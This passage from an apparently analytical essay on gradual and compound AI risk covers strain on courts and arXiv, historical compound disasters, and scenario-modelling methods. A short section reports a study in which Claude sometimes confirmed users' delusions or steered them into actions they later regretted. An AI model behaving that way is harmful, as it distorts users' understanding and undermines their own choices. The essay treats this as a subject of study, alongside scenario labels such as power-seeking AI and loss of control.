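If the number of cases with lawyers had stayed the same, the rise from 11% to 16.8% would mean about 63% more self-represented cases but only 7% more cases overall. Even 7% can matter to a court that is nearly full. In the simplest model of a queue, with one judge and cases arriving at random, the average time from filing to decision is

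$$T = \frac{s}{1-u}$$

where $s$ is the average time the judge works on a case and $u$ is the fraction of the judge's time that cases take up. If the judge is busy 90% of the time, a decision takes 10 times as long as the work itself. With 7% more cases, the judge is busy 96% of the time and a decision takes 27 times as long.

Real courts have many judges and can postpone minor matters, so they probably won't slow down this much. But judges can keep the queue short by spending less time on each case. Their decisions might then get worse while the statistics on delay still look fine.

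So far the evidence shows strain, not erosion. Shah and Levy found little change in the quality of self-represented cases, although those cases aren't ending any sooner. ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* reports that federal judges have called the trend an "existential threat" to the judiciary but accept that AI could widen access to justice. One beneficiary, a software engineering manager named Zhong who speaks English as a second language, called AI "a game changer" in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. A court that hears from people it used to shut out is gathering information better than before, even if its staff are exhausted.

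### Cases that never existed

Lawyers and litigants have also filed documents that cite cases invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court dealt with such material. It held 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison (2025), and 712 by late December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). New entries therefore arrived about twice as fast in 2026 as in the second half of 2025.

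These numbers are still small. US federal district courts alone receive about 300,000 new civil lawsuits a year, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. The count also depends on how hard people look for fakes, and it leaves out those nobody caught.

Many of the people who cite cases invented by AI have no lawyer, but professionals do it too. In 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. According to the Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the reference is understood to have come from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A professional can therefore rely on AI without opening a chatbot. Specialist legal research tools also make errors. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*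 (2026), found error rates of 17% to 33% in these tools, though newer systems may do better.

Courts have adapted. A New York federal judge ended a case because of an attorney's invented citations and ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Charlotin's database includes a German case in which the court cut an expert witness's fee to nothing, and a Colombian case in which the country's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order because it contained false quotations. One US state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

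Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* points out that such filings persist despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Judges have complained that checking them takes time from the dispute itself. In Indiana, a plaintiff asked for and received permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", then filed one that contained more invented material.

AI's role is clearer here than in the growth of lawsuits, but the harm to the courts is less clear, because the database consists mostly of fakes that courts caught. In the Colombian case, a false quotation appeared in a judge's order before a higher court caught it. Erosion would mean that more fakes go undetected, which the database can't measure.

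An invented case is one of the easiest errors to catch automatically because a computer can check whether the case exists, and Charlotin has built a tool that does this. But many entries in the database concern real cases that someone misdescribed, and a person or another AI system has to read the case to catch those errors. If AI tools stop inventing cases but keep misreading real ones, courts could see fewer scandals and more undetected mistakes.

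### arXiv's cap on submissions

Scientists use arXiv to share papers before peer review, and volunteers moderate the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an arXiv announcement, reports that the server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then two years to nearly double again. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

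From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

The cap was arXiv's third new restriction in about a year. arXiv had already begun accepting computer science surveys and opinion papers only after peer review. In May 2026 it announced penalties for papers with clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as fake references or a chatbot's leftover remarks. The penalties apply to every listed author, according to the blog Economist Writing Every Day. Experts quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce them on such a scale.

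The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can get around it by taking turns, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) noted. In October arXiv received 42,152 papers, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At the average growth rate of the previous two years, the total would have been about 41,500. The cap has not visibly reduced submissions so far, but one month of data is weak evidence.

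It is unclear how much of the growth is due to AI. If arXiv submissions had kept growing at their 2016 to 2024 pace, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, some 15,600 fewer than it did. Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. Some of the additional papers are presumably good research that AI helped people finish sooner. Others may be about AI rather than written by it, since submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years.

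That last figure comes from Avasthi (2026), who thinks the cap is a mistake. AI lets some researchers get from a question to a result in days instead of months, yet the cap ties the amount of science that arXiv accepts to the hours its volunteers can spare. Even rejected papers count towards an author's limit. arXiv exists to share research quickly and openly, and it is giving up some of that openness to protect its ability to check papers. Whether this counts as successful adaptation or mild erosion depends partly on whether the cap proves temporary.

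Trust in papers is a separate problem. Researchers at Columbia University checked 2.5 million biomedical papers for fabricated references, according to the news site ChatAI. The share of papers in which they found any rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Over 99% of papers had no detected fabrications, but a journal has to check every paper's references to find the exceptions.

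### How much people defer to AI

Judges and editors could also weaken their institutions from inside by letting AI do their thinking. The largest body of data on deference to AI comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a paper co-written by researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

Severe problems were rare. In about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), Claude did something that could seriously distort the user's view of reality, such as confirming a delusion. About one in 2,100 contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about one in 5,500 contained signs that AI had led a user to act against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and later regretting it. The researchers treat the last two figures as minimums because people seldom return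 to a chat to report their regrets.

Milder cases were more common in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of this kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Among conversations that users rated, such risks became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave the risky conversations better ratings than average, so training models only to please users could make the problem worse.

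These data provide little information about institutions. The study treats technical help as harmless, and it doesn't count the loss of a skill unless a person needs that skill to understand the world or act on their values. Its example is a traveller who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. That is reasonable for one traveller, but a shipping company needs somebody who would notice if the GPS were wrong. The study would record almost no harm in a tax office whose staff accepted every technical judgement from AI.

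The invented citations show that some lawyers relied on AI too heavily on particular occasions, but not that lawyers have forgotten how to do research. To show that, someone would have to test the same lawyers without AI several years apart.

### Institutions that cope

Much of this record counts against Hartzog and Silbey's prediction. Courts found fake citations, punished the people responsible and rewrote their rules. arXiv changed its policies three times in about a year and kept publishing. More people without lawyers are reaching federal courts, and the quality of their cases has changed little. Researchers finish some work much faster.

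Horwitz also recalls that when newspapers replaced typewriters and typesetting machines with computers, journalism survived and in some ways benefited. Refusing a new technology can also be dangerous. Typesetters went on strike against the change, and the strike failed to stop it but helped to close four newspapers.

AI could also help institutions handle the volume of work it creates. The most accurate of the models researchers tested on Colombian law might be good enough to sort filings for a judge to read. But institutions would have to delegate more to AI. A court that used AI to read the filings it had no time for would clear its backlog, though its judges would know less about what people were asking them to decide.

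### Why no axis shows it

None of these cases comes close to a catastrophe. Erosion matters mostly because it makes other dangers worse, including the modest shock in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. A simple way to write this is

$$H = (1 - R)\,(h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_n)$$

where each $h$ is the harm that one problem would do if nobody responded, and $R$ is the share of harm that institutions prevent. Suppose three problems would each do 10 units of harm. If institutions prevent 90% of it, the total is 3. If they prevent 80%, the total is 6. Adding a fourth problem of the same size, with institutions still preventing 90%, would raise the total only to 4.

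If institutions go from preventing 90% of harm to preventing 80%, they might still look healthy, but every problem does twice as much damage. Because $R$ multiplies all the other terms, a framework that omits it misses its interaction with every other factor. GO-Science comes close to omitting $R$ by leaving out government action, and Mengesha and colleagues come close by assuming a competent government.

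Adding an axis for response capacity is hard because capacity depends on workload as well as on the institution itself. If filings double, a court with the same judges, budget and skills becomes less able to respond, but a planner who tracked only staff and spending would miss this. CFG would probably have excluded capacity anyway, because it was looking for independent parameters and capacity depends on how widely people use AI and how governments react.

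A single score would also hide changes in opposite directions. It has become easier to bring a case in US federal court, and caseloads have grown, while arXiv has become stricter and less open. We also cannot use a court's success in catching fake citations to predict how a regulator would handle a failing bank or a dangerous AI model.

The decline may also be hard to see while it is happening. Shah and Levy could measure the burden on federal courts because those courts log every motion and order, but 40 of the 94 districts still didn't provide complete data. An office that kept no such log could get worse for years before anyone could prove it.

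## Catastrophes without an extreme cause in climate, industry and finance

Widespread use of AI is too recent to show whether moderate conditions can combine into a disaster. Weather, industrial accidents and financial crises have much longer records, and researchers in all three fields have described disasters that seem to fit this pattern.

### A near-flood in the Netherlands

Climate scientists call such combinations *compound events*. In 2012 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave several definitions, one of which covers events that are "not themselves extreme but lead to an extreme event or impact when combined". A broader definition from 2018, repeated in *A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020), covers any combination of "multiple drivers and/or hazards"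 that contributes to risk for society or the environment. The 2018 definition includes a severe drought during a record heatwave, so not every compound event has moderate causes.

An emergency in the north of the Netherlands in January 2012 arguably had no extreme cause. *Analysis of a compounding surge and precipitation event in the Netherlands* (van den Hurk, van Meijgaard and colleagues, 2014) examines the affected area, which lies at about sea level and drains its rainwater into the North Sea at low tide. More than 60 mm of rain fell there in five days. Over the same days, storms pushed the sea so high that no water could drain out for five low tides in a row. The inland water rose past its warning level, and the authorities ordered evacuations and opened emergency overflow areas.

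The rain and the storm surge were each of a size that the area can expect about once in ten years. Earlier rain had already soaked the ground, a third cause given in *Experience from practice* (van Oldenborgh, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2013).

To find out how much the coincidence mattered, van den Hurk and colleagues simulated 800 years of weather and calculated the inland water level. They then paired the rain from one simulation with the sea levels from another, so that heavy rain and high seas coincided only by chance. The water passed the warning level about once in 150 years in these shuffled records, but more than twice as often in the original ones, because the same low-pressure systems brought both the rain and the wind. An analyst who knew exactly how often each hazard occurred, but assumed that they were unrelated, would have missed more than half of the risk.

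The most extreme surges and rainfall seldom came together. The strongest surges came mainly from October to December, when fast winds pushed the rain across the area before much of it could fall there. The heaviest rain came mostly in summer, from slow-moving weather systems. Storms that brought a lot of both combined features of the two types. A planner who looked only at the worst surges and the worst downpours could therefore have overlooked some of the most dangerous storms. This is close to the theoretical case in which a factor does more harm at a moderate level than at its extreme.

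The storm was moderate only in comparison with the much rarer storms that Dutch engineers plan for. Five-day rainfall this heavy occurs once in ten years. Since a year has 73 five-day periods, that puts it in the top 0.14% of them, which is very heavy rain by everyday standards.

Van der Wiel, Selten and colleagues (2020) found in *Ensemble climate-impact modelling* that moderate weather conditions can cause extreme impacts when they coincide, and that extreme weather doesn't always have extreme impacts. Interactions between hazards can also lower risk. In *Multi-hazard dependencies can increase or decrease risk*, Hillier, Matthews and colleagues (2020) used records from a rail network to show that some hazards tend not to occur in the same season. An analyst who ignored this would overestimate the worst case.

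### Four small failures at Three Mile Island

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of industrial accidents after part of a reactor melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow identifies two properties that make a system dangerous. In an *interactively complex* system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't quickly understand. A *tightly coupled* system has little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. Perrow argues that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent one.

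According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at about 4 a.m. on 28 March. Without that water, the steam generators couldn't carry heat away from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. The control room instruments indicated that it was shut, so the operators didn't know that cooling water was escaping as steam.

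No instrument measured the water level in the reactor. The operators relied on the level in a connected tank, which was high, and assumed that water still covered the core. The falling pressure made the main cooling pumps vibrate, so the operators switched them off. They also cut back the emergency cooling water to avoid overfilling the tank. The core overheated, and more than half of it melted.

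Perrow counts four separate failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. The whole core might have melted if someone who had just arrived, about two hours into the accident, had not worked out what was wrong.

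Perrow's theory is itself a low-dimensional framework. It has two axes, complexity and coupling, and places nuclear plants where both are high. Two axes can therefore be enough to identify where this kind of accident is likely, provided that they describe how the parts of a system are connected, but not to predict which valve will stick. Each failure in the accident was small, but the plant was near the extreme end of both axes, which complicates the claim that the accident had no extreme cause.

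Three Mile Island also did little harm outside the plant. The roughly two million people living nearby received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray, and investigators found no detectable health effects. The 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. But Perrow attributes both Bhopal and the Chernobyl nuclear accident to large, avoidable mistakes, so these much deadlier accidents fit the theory less well than Three Mile Island does.

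Even Bhopal required several conditions at once. The plant had to release a large amount of poison, the wind had to carry it towards people, and those people had to be living close by, without any warning, in homes that let the gas in. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but in each case some other condition was missing. Perrow concludes that "it is very hard to have a catastrophe". This suggests that such disasters are rare, but a regulator could easily have mistaken the lack of a catastrophe in those 17 cases for evidence that the plants were safe.

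### The reply from high-reliability researchers

Other researchers doubted that accidents in such systems are inevitable, because some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), and considered them the most extreme activity their group had observed. In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Consolini drew on the same group's visits to carriers, air traffic control centres and a Californian electricity company, and found far higher reliability than theories of organisation predicted. Researchers in this tradition credit constant training, backups, a habit of learning from near misses, and leaders who give safety a high priority.

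In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that both sides are partly wrong. They point out that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. These organisations also understand their technology almost completely. NASA, by contrast, flew the Space Shuttle with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems, and the vehicle had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it.

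Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy. They agree that redundancy can backfire, as it did in the Amazon outage of 2025. At a reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling, and they can limit the damage from accidents they didn't foresee, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

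AI is more like the Shuttle than the aircraft carrier in this respect, because developers can't fully explain how their models reach decisions. Relying on good training and a safety culture alone is therefore risky. Organizations can still loosen the coupling. For example, a hospital can keep enough staff to work without its AI system for a week.

### How mortgage losses became a world crisis

The 2008 financial crisis is a stronger example of a small cause with a large effect. Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compares three figures in *The Crisis* (2009), the published version of a lecture he gave in November 2008.

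| | Amount | Multiple of the initial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated losses on US subprime mortgages, October 2007 | $250 billion | 1 |
| Forecast loss of world output, 2008 to 2015 | $4,700 billion | About 20 |
| Fall in the value of stock markets, September 2007 to November 2008 | $26,400 billion | About 100 |

Subprime mortgages are home loans to riskier borrowers. The figure for lost output was a forecast made in the middle of the crisis, and it overlaps with the loss in share prices, which partly reflect expected output. Even so, the damage was many times larger than the bad loans.

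Blanchard names four conditions that made this possible. US house prices had risen every year since 1991, so lenders and investors underestimated the risk of a fall. Banks had combined mortgages into securities so complicated that outsiders could hardly value them. Financial institutions had also become much more connected. Foreign claims held by banks from five large economies grew from $6.3 trillion in 2000 to $22 trillion in June 2008. Finally, banks had high *leverage*, meaning they financed their investments mostly with borrowed money and had little capital of their own to absorb losses.

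Leverage mattered so much because the more leveraged a bank was, the more assets a given loss could force it to sell. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $4 of capital, and must keep its capital at 4% of its assets. If it loses $1 on mortgages, it has $99 of assets and $3 of capital. That $3 can support only $75 of assets, so the bank must sell $24 of them unless it can raise new capital. If it had started with $10 of capital and a 10% requirement, the same loss would have forced it to sell only $9.

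When many banks sell similar assets at once, there are few buyers and prices fall. That reduces the capital of all the other banks that hold those assets, so they have to sell too. Blanchard describes a second mechanism, a modern kind of bank run, in which lenders stop renewing short-term loans to a bank they no longer trust. The bank then has to sell assets to repay them, which pushes prices down further.

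In the 2000s, the size of an economic shock was a poor guide to the damage it did. Before the financial crisis, Blanchard expected the US economy to withstand a fall in house prices better than most, because so many investors would share the losses. He would have been right if everyone had known who had lost what, but mortgage securities were so hard to value that uncertainty spread to every institution that might hold them. The steep rise in oil prices from the early 2000s to mid-2008 was a much larger shock, yet Blanchard notes that it had only a small apparent effect on economic activity.

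The crisis fits Kasirzadeh's picture of a modest trigger in a fragile system better than the idea that every condition was moderate, because leverage was extreme in parts of the system. At the end of 2006, specialised bond insurers had $34 billion of capital behind more than $3 trillion of assets, so losses of little more than 1% would have used up all their capital. A framework with an axis for leverage could have revealed the danger if it covered those insurers, which were outside normal regulation.

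### Britain's missing pandemic

The UK's pandemic preparations are a rare test of a small set of scenarios in a real emergency. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, says the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Influenza had topped the government's risk assessments since 2005. The 2019 assessment contained two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease, which fill two cells of a two-by-two grid.

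| | Influenza | Another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| Limited outbreak | No scenario | 200 deaths, 2,000 other casualties |
| Pandemic | 820,000 deaths, 32.8 million other casualties | No scenario |

Covid belonged in the empty cell at the bottom right. Officials had considered a disease on that scale and a new virus other than influenza, but never a disease that was both. They had based the scenario for a new virus on the 2002 to 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that did not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic.

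Hallett rejects the claim that nobody could have foreseen Covid, because two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already shown that such outbreaks were possible. The "Russian flu" of 1889 to 1894, which killed about 132,000 people in the UK, may be an even older precedent, since Hallett's table of past pandemics lists a coronavirus as one possible cause.

This case also shows that preparing for the worst case protects people in a milder one only if the same measures work in both. Covid killed far fewer people in the UK than the 820,000 in the influenza scenario, though lockdowns and vaccines helped to keep the number down. Planners had assumed that pandemic influenza would spread whatever the government did, so they prepared to treat the sick and manage the deaths. They expected contact tracing to stop the disease only in the small-outbreak scenario, and no scenario required it on a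 national scale. When Covid arrived, the UK had no contact-tracing system that it could expand quickly enough.

The assessments also treated most emergencies separately. In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, warned that they did not capture how one risk could amplify another. The official in charge agreed to look into this, but the pandemic began within months. The government had also never assessed the risks of its own countermeasures, such as lockdown, which was partly responsible for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

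A wider set of scenarios would have had to vary how deadly the disease is, how it passes from person to person, and how often people without symptoms spread it. Three levels of deadliness, four routes of transmission, and symptomless spread that is either common or rare give 24 possible diseases. Planners would also need to consider each disease with and without government intervention, which makes 48 scenarios. They would then have to work out the effects on the economy, on overstretched hospitals and on people already in poor health.

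Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments, told the Inquiry that it didn't have the capacity to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. That is a good reason not to write 48, but just one more would have filled the empty cell. Hallett accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, so planners didn't need to move it from the top of the list. Their mistake was using it to represent every other kind of pandemic.

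The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. The UK's 2022 assessment includes more general pandemic scenarios, but according to Hallett it doesn't appear to mention connected risks.

### How far the comparison goes

These cases are good evidence that disasters can arise from combinations of factors that each look harmless alone. They don't indicate how common such disasters are, because researchers chose them for their unusual causes. Perrow writes that accidents in which a single component fails are "vastly more frequent" than those in which small failures interact.

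None of the cases came close to an existential catastrophe. Covid was by far the deadliest, with more than 7 million reported deaths worldwide by March 2024, or less than 0.1% of the world's population. The true number is probably much higher. Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophic harm is a tenth of humanity, more than a hundred times the reported deaths, and even a harm that large would allow for recovery.

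In each case, people outside the failing system could also step in. Regulators tightened the rules for nuclear plants after Three Mile Island, and governments rescued banks in 2008. Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh worry about a future in which nobody can step in any more, and past recoveries can't show whether such a future is possible.

The comparison is more useful for choosing axes. At Three Mile Island and in the financial crisis, the danger came from how tightly the parts were connected and how little they held in reserve. For AI, the equivalents might be how many essential services depend on one model, how fast an error spreads between them, and how long they could operate without the model. GO-Science and CFG have no axis for any of these.

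Estimating how such factors combine would be much harder for AI than for Dutch floods. Van den Hurk and colleagues had a weather model and a model of the local drains that the water board used every day. Even so, they warn that errors in how the models link rain to storm surges could significantly affect their results.

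## Scenario models with many dimensions, and expert surveys

If frameworks miss pathways because they have too few axes, an obvious remedy is to add more. People in a workshop can consider only a few factors at once, but a computer can keep track of dozens. Researchers have tried this for AI, and how many of the missing pathways they recovered depended less on the number of factors than on how they combined them.

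### Fifteen million futures

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) presents a scenario model with 14 dimensions. Six describe the technology, including how capable AI becomes, how fast it improves and how widely it spreads. Three cover the race to develop AI and the dangers that follow. The other five concern control, including who develops the most advanced AI and how strong international governance is.

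Like GO-Science and CFG, they used *morphological analysis*, forming combinations of settings and discarding the inconsistent ones. Four of the dimensions have four settings and ten have three, which allows

$$4^4 \times 3^{10} = 15{,}116{,}544$$

combinations. (The paper puts the number of settings at 47, but its table of results lists 46, and 46 produce this total.) Someone who read one combination a minute, day and night, would need nearly 29 years.

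To narrow this down, Kilian and colleagues invited machine-learning researchers, safety teams at AI companies, analysts of emerging technology and members of online AI safety forums to complete surveys. 79 people rated how likely each setting was, and 42 rated how much it would affect society and security. People new to the field gave scattered ratings, while experienced respondents stayed closer to the middle. On a scale from 0 to 1, the settings rated highest for impact were a very fast takeoff (0.88), an AI arms race (0.86) and AI systems that seek influence (0.84).

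Respondents rated each setting separately, and the researchers then scored 1,120 pairs of settings by averaging the two ratings in each pair. For example, human-level AI had an impact of 0.74 and a competitive takeoff had 0.50, so the pair scored about 0.62.

Because the model averages separate ratings, it cannot capture interactions between settings. A pair can never score worse than its more harmful member, so two settings with an impact of 0.5 always score 0.5 together, even if the combination would bring down a government. The pairs that score worst always combine two extremes, such as a very fast takeoff and an arms race. The model therefore includes millions of combinations of moderate settings but cannot identify which of them are dangerous.

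The paper also reports correlations between the ratings, such as 0.97 between how widely AI spreads and what kind of race develops, and treats them as signs that the dimensions depend on one another. But ratings can be correlated without either factor making the other more harmful, for example if some respondents were more worried about AI than others.

### What the fourteen dimensions recovered

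A clustering algorithm sorted the scored pairs into four groups, and the researchers wrote a scenario for each.

| Scenario | AI in this future | Advanced AI arrives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Limited and decentralised | After more than 40 years | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Moderately capable, with several competing powers | In 20 to 40 years | Structural risk |
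| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many simple agents in connected networks | In 20 to 40 years | Agents whose goals conflict with people's |
| Emergence | Very fast takeoff in a secret, centralised programme | Within 20 years | AI that seeks power |

The groups run roughly from lowest to highest score, so the four scenarios lie more or less along a single line from mild to severe. This last step removed much of the detail in the 14 dimensions.

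Even so, Accelerating Change is a full scenario built mostly from moderate conditions, which is rare in frameworks with fewer axes. Kilian and colleagues call it one of the more plausible, middle-of-the-road futures. In this scenario, technology changes faster than institutions can manage, and large companies replace states as the dominant powers. This is close to gradual disempowerment, although the companies' control over industry is far from moderate.

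The danger in that scenario is structural risk, which the survey defined as subtle changes in society and a greater risk of conflict as AI takes over more decisions. Respondents gave it a likelihood of 0.61, almost the same as misuse (0.62), but an impact of only 0.58, compared with 0.71 for misuse and 0.68 for failures of AI systems. Kilian and colleagues suspect that structural risks merely look less threatening because they work indirectly. Their example is recommendation algorithms, whose small, constant nudges could change what people want over a generation.

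The model covers the other candidate pathways less well. Its dimension for the dominant danger allows only one of misuse, failure or structural risk at a time, so it can't represent a polycrisis. It at least partly covers correlated failure, since the survey's description of failures mentions cascades and Shadow Intelligent Networks includes runaway distributed systems. It doesn't cover institutional erosion, because the governance dimensions describe rules for AI, and a country could have excellent rules while its courts and regulators were too overwhelmed to apply them.

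The ratings also reflect opinion from before ChatGPT. Respondents thought advanced AI was much more likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years than within 20. Balancing Act depends on the lowest capability setting, in which AI stays about as capable as it was in 2022, a level it passed long ago.

### Seven labels for six risks

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses dimensions to describe dangers instead of futures. It gives each of six risks a label on seven dimensions:

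- **Intent:** whether someone means to cause harm.
- **Competency:** whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- **Entity:** whether people, AI systems or both cause the harm.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent or many are involved.
- **Linearity:** whether the harm follows a direct path or arises from feedback and cascades.
- **Reach:** whether it falls mainly on those involved or on outsiders.
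- **Order:** whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of one.

These labels separate two dangers that a single axis for human control would combine. Sudden loss of control involves a single AI system and a direct path to harm. Gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves many agents and follows an indirect path. According to the paper, the distinction matters in practice because traditional risk management suits direct paths, while indirect paths need methods for examining the whole system.

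Going through the unused combinations of labels can also reveal missing risks. None of the six risks is defined by AI failing at its task. The paper's summary table labels four of them "competent" and the other two "variable". One unused combination is unintentional, incompetent, multi-agent and non-linear, which would describe a correlated failure, in which many systems make the same mistake.

The entry for gradual loss of control is less careful than the scheme. It defines the risk using Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that disruptions accumulate and wear down resilience, but the pathway it describes is Kulveit and colleagues' account of AI displacing workers. That pathway is a linear sequence, without the feedback that "non-linear" implies. The risk's order is "variable" in the text but first-order in the summary table. The difference matters because the paper's own example of a second-order effect,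 political instability after mass unemployment, is central to most slow pathways.

The paper analyses each risk separately but acknowledges that real risks interact. In its example, an AI race leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Seven labels for each risk cannot show how much worse the three dangers would be together.

### Cross-impact balance

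Some methods focus on how factors interact. In a *cross-impact balance*, experts score how strongly each setting of one factor promotes or restricts each setting of the others, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. A computer then checks every combination of settings and keeps the self-consistent ones, in which the influences on each factor favour the setting it already has.

Suppose there are three factors: companies' adoption of AI (limited or wide), auditors (weak or strong) and competition between states (calm or fierce). Experts give these scores:

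| | Effect on wide adoption | Effect on strong auditors | Effect on fierce competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide adoption | | +1 | +1 |
| Strong auditors | +1 | | 0 |
| Fierce competition | +2 | −2 | |

The opposite settings have the opposite effects, so calm competition promotes strong auditors by 2.

The combination of wide adoption, weak auditors and fierce competition sustains itself. Wide adoption gets +2 from fierce competition and −1 from weak auditors, a total of +1, so adoption stays wide. Strong auditors would get +1 from wide adoption and −2 from fierce competition, a total of −1, so the auditors stay weak. Fierce competition gets +1 from wide adoption, so it stays fierce. The only other one of the eight combinations that sustains itself is limited adoption, strong auditors and calm competition.

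A team that screened pairs would probably have discarded the dangerous combination of wide adoption and weak auditors. Wide adoption and strong auditors promote each other, so this combination looks implausible until the team considers competition. The earlier team made the same mistake when it merged adoption and auditing into one axis, and the method guards against it.

The scores also show where an unstable future might go, which an ordinary grid does not. When adoption is wide, auditors are strong and competition is calm, both adoption and competition are under pressure to change. If competition becomes fierce first, auditors weaken and the country ends up in the dangerous combination. If companies cut back on AI first, it ends up in the safe one.

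Cross-impact balance has exposed gaps in one of the world's most widely used sets of climate scenarios, the emissions scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) describe the difficulty of choosing a few consistent storylines without leaving out an important kind of future. They applied the method to the IPCC scenarios and found that experts had overlooked plausible combinations, leaving futures with very carbon-intensive development under-represented. These futures were near the high end of the emissions scale, so the case is better evidence that small scenario sets omit plausible futures than that they omit moderate ones.

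Cross-impact balance can miss slow pathways because it discards combinations that don't last, even if ten years in one of them would be enough to cause a disaster. It keeps the combinations that last whether or not they do any harm, so somebody still has to judge which of them are dangerous.

The results can also depend on a single judgement. If the experts had scored the effect of competition on auditors as 1 instead of 2, four of the eight combinations would pass, counting ties as consistent. The number of judgements also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Kilian and colleagues needed 92 ratings, two for each of 46 settings. A cross-impact balance of the same 14 dimensions would need 1,962 scores, and few experts could give a considered answer to each.

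### Choosing the axes last

In *scenario discovery*, analysts build a simulation with many factors, run it with thousands of different settings and record which runs end badly. They then search for a simple rule that picks out the bad runs, and use the factors in that rule as the axes. The usual method is to choose two axes first and then imagine what happens.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs end in catastrophe, and the search finds that most of these have few AI suppliers and weak auditors. A rule based on those two conditions selects 80 runs, of which 60 are catastrophic. The rule therefore captures 60% of the catastrophic runs, and 75% of the runs it selects are catastrophic, compared with 10% of all runs.

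The 40 catastrophes that the rule misses happen through pathways that analysts have not yet identified. Analysts can set aside the runs they have explained and search again. If a second rule selects 50 of the remaining runs and 25 of them are catastrophic, the two rules together cover 85% of the catastrophes. The last 15 may follow no simple pattern, but analysts can count them, whereas they can't count the catastrophes missed by a grid drawn in a workshop.

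The simulation can use any value of each factor, so its runs include moderate combinations without anyone having to think of them. A rule can set both a lower and an upper limit, so it could identify the catastrophe that occurs only when AI changes at a moderate speed, which no corner scenario contains.

In the earlier example, a catastrophe required five independent causes to be at least moderate. A short rule that names only some of those causes would catch every catastrophe but also raise false alarms.

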